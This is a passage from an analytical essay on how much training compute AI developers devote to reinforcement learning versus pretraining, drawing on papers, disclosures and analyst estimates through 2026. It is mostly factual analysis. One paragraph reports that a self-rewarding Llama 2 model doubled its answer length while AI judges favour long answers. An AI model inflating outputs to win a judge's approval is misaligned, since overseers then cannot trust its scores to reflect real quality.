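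With this method, a 6-billion-parameter model scored 72.5% on a test of common-sense questions. The same model scored 60% when fine-tuned to answer without reasoning, and a fine-tuned GPT-3, about 30 times larger, scored 73%. The method checks answers against an answer key, so it can accept bad reasoning that reaches the right one of five options by luck.

Only a few rounds helped in a later test of the same idea. In *Beyond Human Data* (2023), Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues at Google had PaLM 2 models generate solutions, then trained the models on the correct ones. Repeating the process kept helping on competition mathematics, but on programming problems most of the gain came in the first round, and further rounds lowered test scores. One likely reason is that the programming set had fewer problems, so the model began to overfit.

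Many tasks have no answer key, but another model can judge the outputs, a method called AI feedback. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained one summarising model on preferences from people and another on preferences from a language model. Human judges preferred the first to a fine-tuned baseline 73% of the time and the second 71% of the time. AI judgements were therefore nearly as useful as human ones for summaries, a task language models were already good at. However, they ran only a single round with a fixed judge, so their results are little evidence of what happens when the judge and the model change together.

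*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used the same model to write and judge answers, so training changed both abilities together. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model wrote several answers to each prompt, scored them out of five, and trained on pairs of its best and worst answers. Two rounds raised its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 9.9% to 20.4% on a benchmark judged by another model. Each round added about five points, and the win rate was still rising when the experiment ended. But the average answer also more than doubled in length, and AI judges tend to favour long answers. I'd put less weight on this result than on STaR's, because the loop had no outside check to distinguish better answers from longer ones.

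The loop in *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also generates its own tasks. One model proposes small programming puzzles, such as predicting a program's output or finding an input that produces a given output, and then tries to solve them. Running the program shows whether the solution is right. The model gets a larger reward for proposing puzzles it usually fails, but none for puzzles it never solves, so the puzzles should get harder as it improves. A 7-billion-parameter coding model gained about 10 points on average across coding and mathematics tests. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models were still improving after 200 training steps, while a 3-billion-parameter model had levelled off.

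The "zero" refers only to the data for this stage, since the loop began with a model pretrained on human text and code. Running a program gives an exact answer, but *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar loop to mathematics questions and treated the most common answer among the model's own attempts as correct. The accuracy of those answers fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third as the questions became harder. Errors can be expected to compound in this way when the check depends on the model's own ability.

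DeepSeek-R1 was trained with a short loop of a different kind. According to Lambert, DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by RL directly on the base model, with no supervised fine-tuning, and used it to give the full model its initial reasoning behaviour. R1 itself went through fine-tuning, RL, more fine-tuning on filtered outputs, and a final round of RL. The filtered outputs carried what the model had learned in the first round of RL into the final one.

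The 2026 recipe, which DeepSeek-V4 follows, divides this work among specialist teachers and distils them into one student. Lambert traces it to MiMo-V2-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, and says that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models also use it. Xiaomi says the student matched its teachers after a distillation step that used less than a fiftieth of the compute that conventional fine-tuning and RL would have taken. This is Xiaomi's claim about its own method, but it is consistent with Microsoft AI's experience.

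The graders for each domain check the teachers' work, but distillation adds no new check, so the student can pick up a teacher's mistakes. The recipe Lambert outlines runs once, from one fine-tuned model to the teachers to the student. To repeat it, the developer would have to train the student into a new set of teachers, and there is little public evidence on how many times that would help.

People still supply much of the starting material. RL can only build on solutions the model sometimes finds, so companies buy large numbers of worked examples from human experts, as Patel points out on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write sample solutions and grading rubrics. Compute totals don't include this work, although it supports many loops that look automatic.

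### When model output becomes pretraining data

Developers can also feed a model's output into the next model's pretraining, which is no longer unusual. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a 14-billion-parameter model whose training tokens were 40% synthetic text and 15% rewritten web pages. Nvidia's *Nemotron-CC* (2024) is a dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens, including 1.9 trillion model-generated ones.

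Much of this text is rewritten human writing. For *Kimi K2* (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot AI had a model rephrase factual documents in different styles, and checked each rewritten passage against its source. An early version of Kimi K2 answered 23.8% of factual questions correctly after ten passes over the original documents, and 28.9% after one pass over each of ten rephrasings. Both versions covered the same facts ten times, so the varied wording probably made the difference.

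Mixing synthetic text with ordinary text seems to matter a good deal. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) found that, given large amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds ordinary web text could reach the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Models trained only on synthetic textbook-style text did notably worse.

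Training on unfiltered model output can make models worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on text generated by its predecessor, then repeated the process over several generations. Each model can only write a finite sample of text, which tends to leave out rare facts and phrases, so the next model isn't trained on them. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Keeping 10% of the original human text in each generation's training data made the damage much smaller.

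In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) questioned the set-up of earlier collapse experiments. When they replaced the old data with new model output in every generation, the models got steadily worse. When they added the new output to the old data instead, the decline levelled off. Adding data is closer to what companies do, since they can keep the existing web pages and books. Collapse is a good reason to keep human data and filter what models write, but it doesn't show that synthetic pretraining has to fail.

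Synthetic pretraining makes the split between pretraining and self-improvement hard to define. The illustrative model from the previous section has 100 billion active parameters, 15 trillion tokens of pretraining and an RL run of about 10²⁴ FLOP. If an earlier RL-trained model of the same size wrote 5 trillion of those tokens, writing them took 2 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10¹² = 10²⁴ FLOP, about as much as the RL run. Pretraining on them took another 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Total training compute, including the writing, is about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

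| What counts as self-improvement | FLOP | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| The RL run | 1 × 10²⁴ | 9% |
| The RL run and writing the synthetic text | 2 × 10²⁴ | 18% |
| The RL run, writing the text and pretraining on it | 5 × 10²⁴ | 45% |

If a filter discarded half of what the earlier model wrote, the writing would take twice as much compute and the last figure would rise to 50%. Reusing the text reduces the share of compute that goes to writing it. Phi-4 trained on its synthetic text nearly 14 times on average, so if the model that wrote the text had been the same size, writing it would have taken about 2% of the compute used on it.

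Conventional accounting would count the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP as pretraining, since the model is predicting the next token in a fixed dataset. The compute used to write the data would count as data generation, usually outside the final training run. This can be a large amount. The Olmo team's data generation took several times as many chip-hours as pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model, though on older chips.

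Whether the 45% is a fair figure depends on what the earlier model wrote. If it rephrased encyclopaedia articles, most of the information came from people, and calling the result self-improvement would be misleading. If it wrote solutions to hard problems and a checker removed the wrong ones, the new model is learning what was discovered through RL. Counting the compute in the third row then seems right to me, even though the run would look like ordinary pretraining from the outside.

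The model that generates the training data may also belong to another company. Patel thinks lagging developers can catch up within months, partly because it is easy to distil data from other companies' public services. The seller would then record the compute as serving customers, and the buyer would record a bill for tokens.

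## What share did reinforcement learning take in models whose training is documented?

Few developers have published compute figures for both pretraining and post-training. Among those that have, post-training's share ranges from 0.2% to 85%, and the large shares all date from 2025 or later. The highest come from Cursor, a maker of coding software that starts from another company's base model, so its figures are a poor guide to the split at companies that do their own pretraining.

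### Before reasoning models

OpenAI gave unusually clear compute figures for InstructGPT, which it made by applying RLHF to GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (each is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP), supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 and RL took 60. Supervised fine-tuning and RL together made up 1.8% of the total.

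An outside estimate, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), agrees with OpenAI that the fine-tuning took about 0.1% of pretraining compute, but puts the stage that used human comparisons at only 0.2%, compared with OpenAI's 1.6% for RL. Part of the gap may come from ordinary pretraining text, which OpenAI mixed into the RL updates because RL alone made the model worse at some standard language tests. OpenAI's figure is the better one to use because the company knew what it had run.

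That 1.8% had a large effect on how people rated the model. OpenAI's labellers preferred the full-sized InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and RLHF raised their ratings more than making the model 100 times larger did. But it brought little or no improvement on several standard language benchmarks. OpenAI concluded that, for the kinds of request its customers made, spending more on this sort of training was better value than building a larger model.

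The proportions fit an analogy that Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, popularized in 2016. If intelligence is a cake, he said, unsupervised learning (which includes predicting the next token) is the bulk of it, supervised learning is the icing and RL is the cherry. LeCun was describing how much information each kind of learning provides, much as Ord did later, though people often use the cake to picture the compute budget. The two can differ widely, because a method that provides very little information can still use most of the compute.

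### DeepSeek-R1 and the models that learned from others

DeepSeek published chip-hours for both V3 and R1, the reasoning model it built on V3's base. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, and extending the context length took another 119,000. Post-training took 5,000 hours, or 0.2% of the total. That share is a little misleading because DeepSeek distilled V3's reasoning ability from R1-series models, and the total excludes the compute used for those models.

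*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero, the version trained by RL alone, ran for 198 hours on 512 chips, or about 101,000 chip-hours. R1 took about 41,000 and creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000. The total of 147,000 chip-hours would cost $294,000 at $2 an hour. Adding this to the compute for V3's base model makes post-training 5% of the total. Counting only R1's own run gives 1.5%, but the higher figure seems fairer, since R1 got its initial reasoning behaviour from R1-Zero. Both percentages leave out the preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran on a 30-billion-parameter model.

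Outside estimates had been much higher. Ege Erdil, whose estimate Epoch AI used in a May 2025 article, thought R1's RL involved about 2 trillion generated tokens and cost around $1 million. He put the compute at 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 20% of V3's pretraining. Even if R1's chips had run as fast as V3's did in pretraining, 147,000 chip-hours would come to only 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and RL normally runs slower. So an informed estimate was more than three times too high, even though a good deal about R1 was public. Estimates for OpenAI's or Google's models are based on less information.

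DeepSeek's $294,000 is consistent with Amodei's January 2025 statement that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on the RL stage was enough for huge gains. Epoch AI wasn't sure whether he had a particular model in mind.

The RL stage of Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra took 140,000 GPU hours, almost the same as R1's, on similar chips. But RL made up less than 1% of Ultra's training compute, compared with 5% of R1's, almost entirely because Ultra's base model took more compute to pretrain. Ultra started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose pretraining took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about twelve times as much as that of V3, R1's base.

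Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used far less compute for reinforcement learning. The training ran for 90 steps, with eight attempts at each of 64 problems per step, and Epoch AI estimates that it produced about 460 million tokens. For a model with 14 billion parameters, that is under 10²⁰ FLOP, or less than 0.01% of pretraining compute.

Nvidia first fine-tuned its model on data generated by R1, and Microsoft used data from OpenAI's o3-mini, so neither model had to learn to reason from scratch. The two models' compute totals exclude the RL used to train R1 and o3-mini, so their tiny RL shares are not evidence that a frontier developer could have succeeded with so little.

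### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI has disclosed less. When it announced o3, it showed a chart of scores on the AIME mathematics competition rising with training compute, with the final o3 using ten times as much as o1. Epoch AI argues that the chart must count only RL compute. The earliest version of o1 on it scored around 25% with about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, which would be very unlikely if pretraining were included.

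Calculating RL's share of o3's training compute from the tenfold rise over o1 requires knowing how much RL compute o1 used relative to pretraining. If the two models had the same base model, as SemiAnalysis believes, and o1's RL used 1% as much compute as pretraining, then o3's RL used 10% as much, or 9% of o3's total. If o1's RL instead used 5% as much, like R1's, then RL took a third of o3's total.

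In February 2025, between those two models, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which relied on a very large pretraining run. Each whole-number GPT had used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before, and OpenAI probably intended GPT-4.5 to be GPT-5. It was widely seen as a disappointment. Josh You of Epoch says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic, and regarded this as a disaster.

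GPT-5 followed in August and very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that, until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. From around September 2024, new reasoning methods made tripling post-training at least as useful as tripling pretraining, and far cheaper. For a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, tripling pretraining adds $400 million, compared with $4 million for tripling post-training.

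The new methods also let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining, though Epoch warns that this figure is rough and varies by benchmark. In Epoch's illustration, a developer could replace the $200 million run with one costing $20 million, keep post-training at $2 million, and end up with an equally good model. Post-training's share would rise from 1% to 9% with no extra spending on it, so RL's share can grow simply because developers do less pretraining.

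Epoch AI argues that OpenAI mostly lacked the time to apply the new methods to GPT-4.5, or to do enough post-training on a smaller model to match GPT-4.5's total training compute. Post-training at a new scale takes many experiments, each of which costs more on a larger model, and it needs tasks and data that take months to design and collect. Anthropic was ahead in coding, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023, so OpenAI did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released the result. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, but Epoch doubts that this was decisive, because OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one.

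Chips were also scarce. If GPT-5 had continued the old trend, its pretraining would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP. Josh You told Transformer that such a run would need at least 200,000 GPUs, and probably more, and that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025. Using perhaps half of them for three months would have left too few for experiments and for serving customers.

SemiAnalysis's claim that GPT-5 reused the GPT-4o base fits this account and goes further, since it would mean that OpenAI did no new full pretraining run for GPT-5. Both accounts are reconstructions by outsiders. The reduction in compute applies only to the final run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

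Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would reverse the dip in training compute and probably use more than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that scaling post-training had taken little compute only because post-training started so small. Once post-training is a large part of the total, tripling it takes nearly as much extra compute as tripling everything. OpenAI was also about to have many more chips. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, made a similar case, writing that the scaling of pretraining would resume once reasoning reached the same diminishing returns.

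Transformer reports the prediction as one about pretraining compute, but Epoch was predicting total training compute and said the increase could come from either pretraining or RL. Confirming the prediction would therefore not show which stage had grown. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 in September 2026, but testing the prediction requires compute totals for both GPT-6 and GPT-4.5, and outsiders have only estimates even for GPT-4.5.

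### From a tenth to more than half

xAI was the first to claim that RL compute roughly equalled pretraining compute, in a bar chart shown at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025. The company didn't give totals in FLOP or chip-hours, and a launch slide is weak evidence for an exact share. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost around $500 million, so if the bars are roughly right, the RL stage was very large. Transformer notes that reviewers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and quotes Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University, who thought xAI had tried to "brute force their way to a result".

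The next figure DeepSeek disclosed was much lower. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) argues that open models were falling behind closed ones partly because their developers put too little compute into post-training. DeepSeek therefore gave post-training a budget of more than 10% of the pretraining cost, or at least 9% of the two combined. This covered RL on specialist models in six domains and on the final model, with over 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for tasks that involve tools.

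If "pretraining cost" means V3's original run, 10% of it is about 266,000 chip-hours, nearly twice what R1 took. DeepSeek also did more pretraining for V3.2, on about 946 billion tokens, to train the model to use an attention mechanism that needs less compute. At V3's rate of 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, this would have taken about 170,000 chip-hours, more than R1's entire post-training. RL is therefore not necessarily responsible for all the changes in a model after its first pretraining run.

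SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2026 that Alibaba's Qwen team was using about 5% as much compute for post-training as for pretraining. It estimated that the figure for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was probably under 5% at launch. Google raised the amount for Gemini 3, but SemiAnalysis still thought it was small compared with what other leading companies were using. SemiAnalysis doesn't explain how it arrived at these numbers, and the case of R1 shows that such estimates can be far off.

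The Olmo 3 figures are more reliable. RL took 8% of the chip-hours for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, but well under 1% of the FLOP. Ettinger and colleagues say that all of post-training took about nine days. They ran each stage several times to find good settings, since there is less theory to guide that choice for RL than for pretraining. Testing the model between stages also used a noticeable amount of compute, because a reasoning model writes long answers to test questions.

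*Introducing Composer 1.5* (February 2026) reported that Cursor had scaled RL twentyfold on the same base model as Composer 1, and that post-training had used more compute than pretraining the base. Post-training therefore took more than half of the total. If most of the post-training was RL, and post-training only just exceeded pretraining, Composer 1's RL would have used about 5% as much compute as pretraining, close to R1's ratio.

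Composer 2, released in March, started from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Cursor didn't mention this in the launch announcement and acknowledged it only after users noticed. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Lee Robinson, a Cursor executive, said about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base and the rest from Cursor's own training. Cursor says its own training made up 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5, which was released in May on the same base.

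These last two figures, 75% and 85%, cover both continued pretraining and RL, and the split between them is not public. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pretraining on mostly code, followed by a short round of fine-tuning and then RL. A test on a smaller Qwen model supported the extra pretraining. Cursor gave three copies of the model different amounts of continued pretraining and then the same RL run, and the copies that had become better at predicting code also earned more reward.

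Cursor's share was so high for three reasons. Moonshot had already pretrained the base model, so Cursor only needed compute for further training. Cursor also needed a model for one kind of work, whereas a general-purpose developer needs broad knowledge, which takes less compute to acquire through pretraining. And the base was modest by frontier standards, with 32 billion active parameters. If Moonshot pretrained it on 15 to 30 trillion tokens (an assumption for illustration), the six-FLOP rule gives 3 to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining, and Cursor's 85% would be roughly 1.6 to 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Added to a pretraining run of 10²⁶ FLOP, about the frontier in 2025, the same training would have been only 14 to 25% of the total.

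Cursor doesn't seem to consider pretraining a solved problem that it can leave to others. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says the company is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. If the compute that made up the 85% stayed the same, it would be 8.5% of the new total. Cursor would have to increase it tenfold to keep its share at 85%.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* found that the model's average score and its best score out of several attempts both rose throughout the RL run, on held-out tasks as well as on tasks from Cursor's own benchmark. This is some evidence that a lot of RL can teach a model new solutions, at least in coding. If RL only made a model more likely to pick solutions it could already find, as critics often argue, the average should rise while the best score stays flat. However, Cursor ran the test itself, and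 a model might still have found the same solutions without RL given many more attempts.

For a model distilled from several specialists, like the one in *DeepSeek-V4*, even a published share would depend on whether it included the compute used to train the specialists. If, for example, ten specialists each used 2% as much compute as pretraining and distillation used 1%, post-training would be 17% of the total with the specialists included and 1% without them.

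The table converts the figures to post-training's share of pretraining and post-training combined, except where it notes that they cover RL alone.

| Model | Pretraining | RL or post-training | Share | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 3,640 petaflop/s-days | 65 petaflop/s-days | 1.8% | Disclosed by OpenAI |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 2.78 million chip-hours | 5,000 chip-hours | 0.2% | Disclosed by DeepSeek |
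| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 2.78 million chip-hours (V3's base) | 147,000 chip-hours | 5% | Disclosed by DeepSeek |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra, 2025 | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | about 10²³ FLOP | under 1% (RL only) | Estimated by Epoch AI from Nvidia's chip-hours |
| Phi-4-reasoning, 2025 | no figure | under 10²⁰ FLOP | under 0.01% (RL only) | Estimated by Epoch AI |
| o3, April 2025 | no figure | 10 times o1's | unknown | OpenAI's chart, as read by Epoch AI |
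| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | no figure | under 5% of pretraining | under 5% | Estimated by SemiAnalysis |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | no figure | similar to pretraining | about half (RL only) | xAI's chart |
| Olmo 3 32B, late 2025 | over 1 million chip-hours | no single figure | 8% (RL only) | Disclosed; calculated from Morrison and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | no figure | over 10% of pretraining | over 9% | Disclosed by DeepSeek |
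| Qwen models, around January 2026 | no figure | about 5% of pretraining | about 5% | Estimated by SemiAnalysis |
| Composer 1.5, February 2026 | no figure | more than pretraining | over 50% | Disclosed by Cursor |
| Composer 2, March 2026 | no figure | about 3 times the base | about 75%, with continued pretraining | Cursor executive, in eWeek |
| Composer 2.5, May 2026 | no figure | about 5.7 times the base | 85%, with continued pretraining | Disclosed by Cursor |

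### Did RL catch up within a year?

In a May 2025 article, Epoch AI forecast that reasoning training could reach the limit of total training compute within about a year. OpenAI had used ten times as much compute for reasoning training in o3 as in o1, released four months earlier. If that growth continued, reasoning training would soon use as much compute as the largest training runs anyone can afford. After that, it could grow only as fast as those runs, around fourfold a year, and Epoch thought progress in reasoning might slow too.

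The forecast relied partly on Erdil's estimate for R1, which was too high, but correcting it makes little difference because RL compute is assumed to grow so fast. If frontier training compute was 10²⁶ FLOP in January 2025 and grows fourfold a year, while RL compute grows tenfold every four months, RL catches up in about 11 months starting from Erdil's 6 × 10²³ FLOP and about 14 months starting from the corrected 1.8 × 10²³.

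RL compute at DeepSeek did not grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would have grown more than 500-fold in the eleven months between R1 and V3.2. If V3.2's post-training budget was 10% of V3's pretraining, it was 1.8 times R1's. The stated figure is "more than 10%", but even 15% would be less than a threefold rise. DeepSeek has far fewer chips than OpenAI, so it may have been unable to keep up.

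Cursor fits the forecast better. Its twentyfold increase took a few months, roughly the forecast pace, and brought post-training compute above that of its base model by February 2026. Growth then slowed. Between Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, two months apart on the same base, Cursor's own training rose from about 3 times the base's compute to 5.7 times. That is a 1.9-fold increase, compared with about 3.2-fold at the earlier pace. Epoch expected growth to slow after parity, though Cursor was well below the frontier in absolute terms and could have slowed for other reasons.

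If xAI's chart is accurate, its RL compute had caught up with pretraining by July 2025, sooner than Epoch AI expected. OpenAI's models prompted the forecast, but there is no OpenAI figure to check it against. In September 2025, Epoch AI wrote that post-training could keep up its rate of growth for not much more than another year, which moved the likely date to around autumn 2026. No company that pretrains its own closed frontier models appears to have published a split for a model released in 2026, so there are still only outside estimates of whether RL has reached that limit at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

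## How do the leading companies divide all of their computing?

Outsiders know more about the total computing of some leading companies than about the training of any of their models. Anthropic and two Chinese developers had to publish accounts to sell shares, and research firms have estimated some of the rest. These figures include experiments, failed runs and sometimes running models for customers, so the share of a company's total computing that goes to RL can differ greatly from RL's share of the computing used to train the models it releases.

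### The final run is a small part of R&D

When MiniMax and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, their offering documents showed how much they had spent on R&D compute. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each company's final training runs and compared it with that spending. For OpenAI, they used an earlier estimate by Epoch AI.

| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Share that went to final runs |
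|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Companies pay for computing months before a model comes out, so Denain and Wu matched each period of spending to the models released one quarter later. They took the training FLOP from Epoch AI's database, or estimated a range where a developer had disclosed too little, and converted it to dollars at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times, choosing utilisation and price at random from plausible ranges. Each repetition used the same values for every model, because high chip prices in a given year affect all of them, so the errors don't average out across models.

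MiniMax's figure is particularly uncertain because training its video model, Hailuo 02, could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That is somewhat too low because the R&D total still includes the research on Hailuo. Z.ai's share may be too high because its disclosed spending covers fees to outside computing providers but not the hardware it owns.

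Each company spent more than three-quarters of the money on experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research, and models it never released. Denain and Wu don't estimate how much went to each, but they point out that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, since chips sit idle between jobs and while researchers fix bugs. If final runs reached 30% utilisation and everything else 15%, final runs that took a tenth of the spending would use 18% of the FLOP.

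A company behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because it can copy what worked elsewhere or train on a leader's outputs. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, and Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation. Z.ai's share doesn't fit, and Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle the question.

The study does not separate pretraining from RL. The OpenAI figure is for 2024, when the company had only begun to scale up RL, so the ratio may have changed since.

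### The estimate that post-training takes more than half

In his November 2026 talk, Lambert showed a SemiAnalysis chart that divides the combined compute of OpenAI and Anthropic by workload. Pretraining's share falls from 67% in the first quarter of 2024 to 7% in the last quarter of 2026. The share for post-training and RL, which the chart treats as one category, rises from 5% to 55%. The remaining share rises from 28% to 38%.

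Lambert labels the later quarters as estimates but doesn't say which quarter they start in. He spoke on 20 November, before the quarter with the 55% figure had ended, so SemiAnalysis must have projected at least part of that figure. The figures for the earlier quarters are also an outsider's reconstruction, because neither company has published such a split.

SemiAnalysis sells research and forecasting models to investors. Its article *Amazon's AI Resurgence*, for example, credits figures on Anthropic's cloud spending to the firm's own "Tokenomics" research. Investors pay for this work because the firm follows chips and data centres closely, so its estimate deserves more weight than a guess. But its customers also want exact numbers where the evidence supports only a range. The chart agrees with the firm's June 2025 forecast that spending on RL would overtake spending on pretraining, which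 is another reason to want independent confirmation.

It matters a great deal whether "post-training and RL" means the training of released models or also the experiments behind them. Lambert's slide has no definition, but the numbers suggest that it includes experiments. If Epoch AI is right that final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D spending in 2024, they can't have taken more than about a tenth of all its compute. Pretraining could only have reached 67% if SemiAnalysis counted a large amount of experimental pretraining as well. (The comparison is loose, since the 67% covers two companies and a single quarter, and a big run can dominate a quarter.)

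A remark by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis also suggests that the chart counts experiments within its two training categories. The AI Corner's *AI labs control world compute* quotes him asking whether companies would still "allocate 40% to inference" when they could use the compute to build more capable AI. If about 40% goes to inference (running finished models), then serving customers accounts for all of the 38% outside the training categories at the end of 2026, leaving no room for a separate research category. Patel works for the firm that made the chart, so his remark helps to interpret the estimate but doesn't confirm it.

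The 55% probably also includes compute for the specialist models used for distillation, for the language models that grade rollouts and for generating fine-tuning data. Lambert attributes the high RL compute at leading companies to graders, monitoring and long tasks, most of which don't appear in smaller published runs.

Even if the chart is right, the companies may be using more compute for pretraining than they used to. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025, or about fourfold growth a year. At that rate, the combined compute of OpenAI and Anthropic would have grown about 45-fold from early 2024 to late 2026. Pretraining compute would then have grown almost fivefold while its share fell from 67% to 7%, and post-training compute would have grown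 about 500-fold.

This helps reconcile the chart with SemiAnalysis's other writing. SemiAnalysis says that post-training alone drove 18 months of gains in OpenAI's models, but also that OpenAI has since fixed its problems with pretraining and can scale it again. It credits Anthropic, xAI and especially Google with significant gains from larger pretraining runs. A company can put more compute into both post-training and pretraining while pretraining's share of the total keeps falling.

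### What Anthropic's accounts show

The best evidence about a leading company's spending comes from Anthropic's *S-1*, the document it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026 before offering shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) uses the accounts to estimate how the company divided its compute spending. The first two rows of the table below come from the filing, and the third and fourth are Tom's Hardware's estimates.

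| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (52%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

Tom's Hardware calculated the last row by subtracting serving and free access from the total. The figure for free access is an upper limit, so the last row is a lower limit. If free access had used no compute, training, research and internal use would have taken 73% of the compute in the first half of 2026.

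The figures show that Anthropic spent at least 1.9 times as much in that half-year on developing models and using them internally as on serving people outside the company. The last row includes the compute Anthropic's own staff used to run Claude, which is inference, and some of that inference was AI-led research. The accounts don't divide the row by training stage, so the same figures would fit a company that spent 60% of its compute on pretraining and 6% on RL, or the reverse.

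Serving took a smaller share in 2026 even though Anthropic's revenue had risen 14-fold. Spending on serving rose only 2.3-fold, so each dollar of it brought in much more revenue. Anthropic told investors that customers consistently wanted more computing than it had, and Tom's Hardware suggests that this shortage of chips also held serving costs down. While it was short of capacity for customers, the company still put at least 66% of its compute spending into R&D and internal use.

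The split between serving and training can also change from hour to hour. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that the company schedules training around the hours when customers are busiest. Chips that serve customers in the afternoon could therefore be training a model at night. An annual split describes how the company used its chips that year, and the company could divide them differently the next year without buying new ones.

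Spending is a less reliable guide to compute in the third quarter, because Anthropic rented a lot of capacity at short notice. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter, more than in the whole first half. About $5 billion of it went to short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than capacity under long contracts. If short-term capacity cost twice as much per chip-hour, that half of the spending bought only about a third of the chip-hours. Anthropic rents short-term capacity when demand exceeds the capacity it has already bought, so if the extra cost is counted as serving, serving's share of spending would be larger than its share of chips.

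Some of the computing that runs Claude may not be in Anthropic's accounts, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to the models through their own cloud services. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says it is debatable whether this capacity should count as the developer's. The developer earns revenue from it but may not be able to switch it to research. Anthropic's own compute came to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, of which 66% went to training, research and internal use. If the cloud companies used another $1 billion of compute for Claude in that period, including it would lower that share to 60%.

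OpenAI has published less about its spending. Epoch AI concludes from reported figures that the company divided its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. R&D compute almost certainly still grew, because half of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents OpenAI had in 2025 is more than twice the 386,000 it had in total in 2024.

These figures provide a partial check on SemiAnalysis' chart, in which the two training categories together take 62% of the combined compute in late 2026. If R&D still took 66% of Anthropic's compute and 50% of OpenAI's, Anthropic would need three-quarters of the two companies' compute for the combined share to reach 62%, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Google DeepMind probably had the most compute in 2025. So either R&D's share has risen at one or both companies, or the chart is somewhat off. A rise is plausible, since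 R&D's share at Anthropic went up by 14 percentage points in a year. Only the 62% total can be checked this way, because no accounts show how it divides into the chart's 7% and 55%.

### How an RL-heavy company can release a pretraining-heavy model

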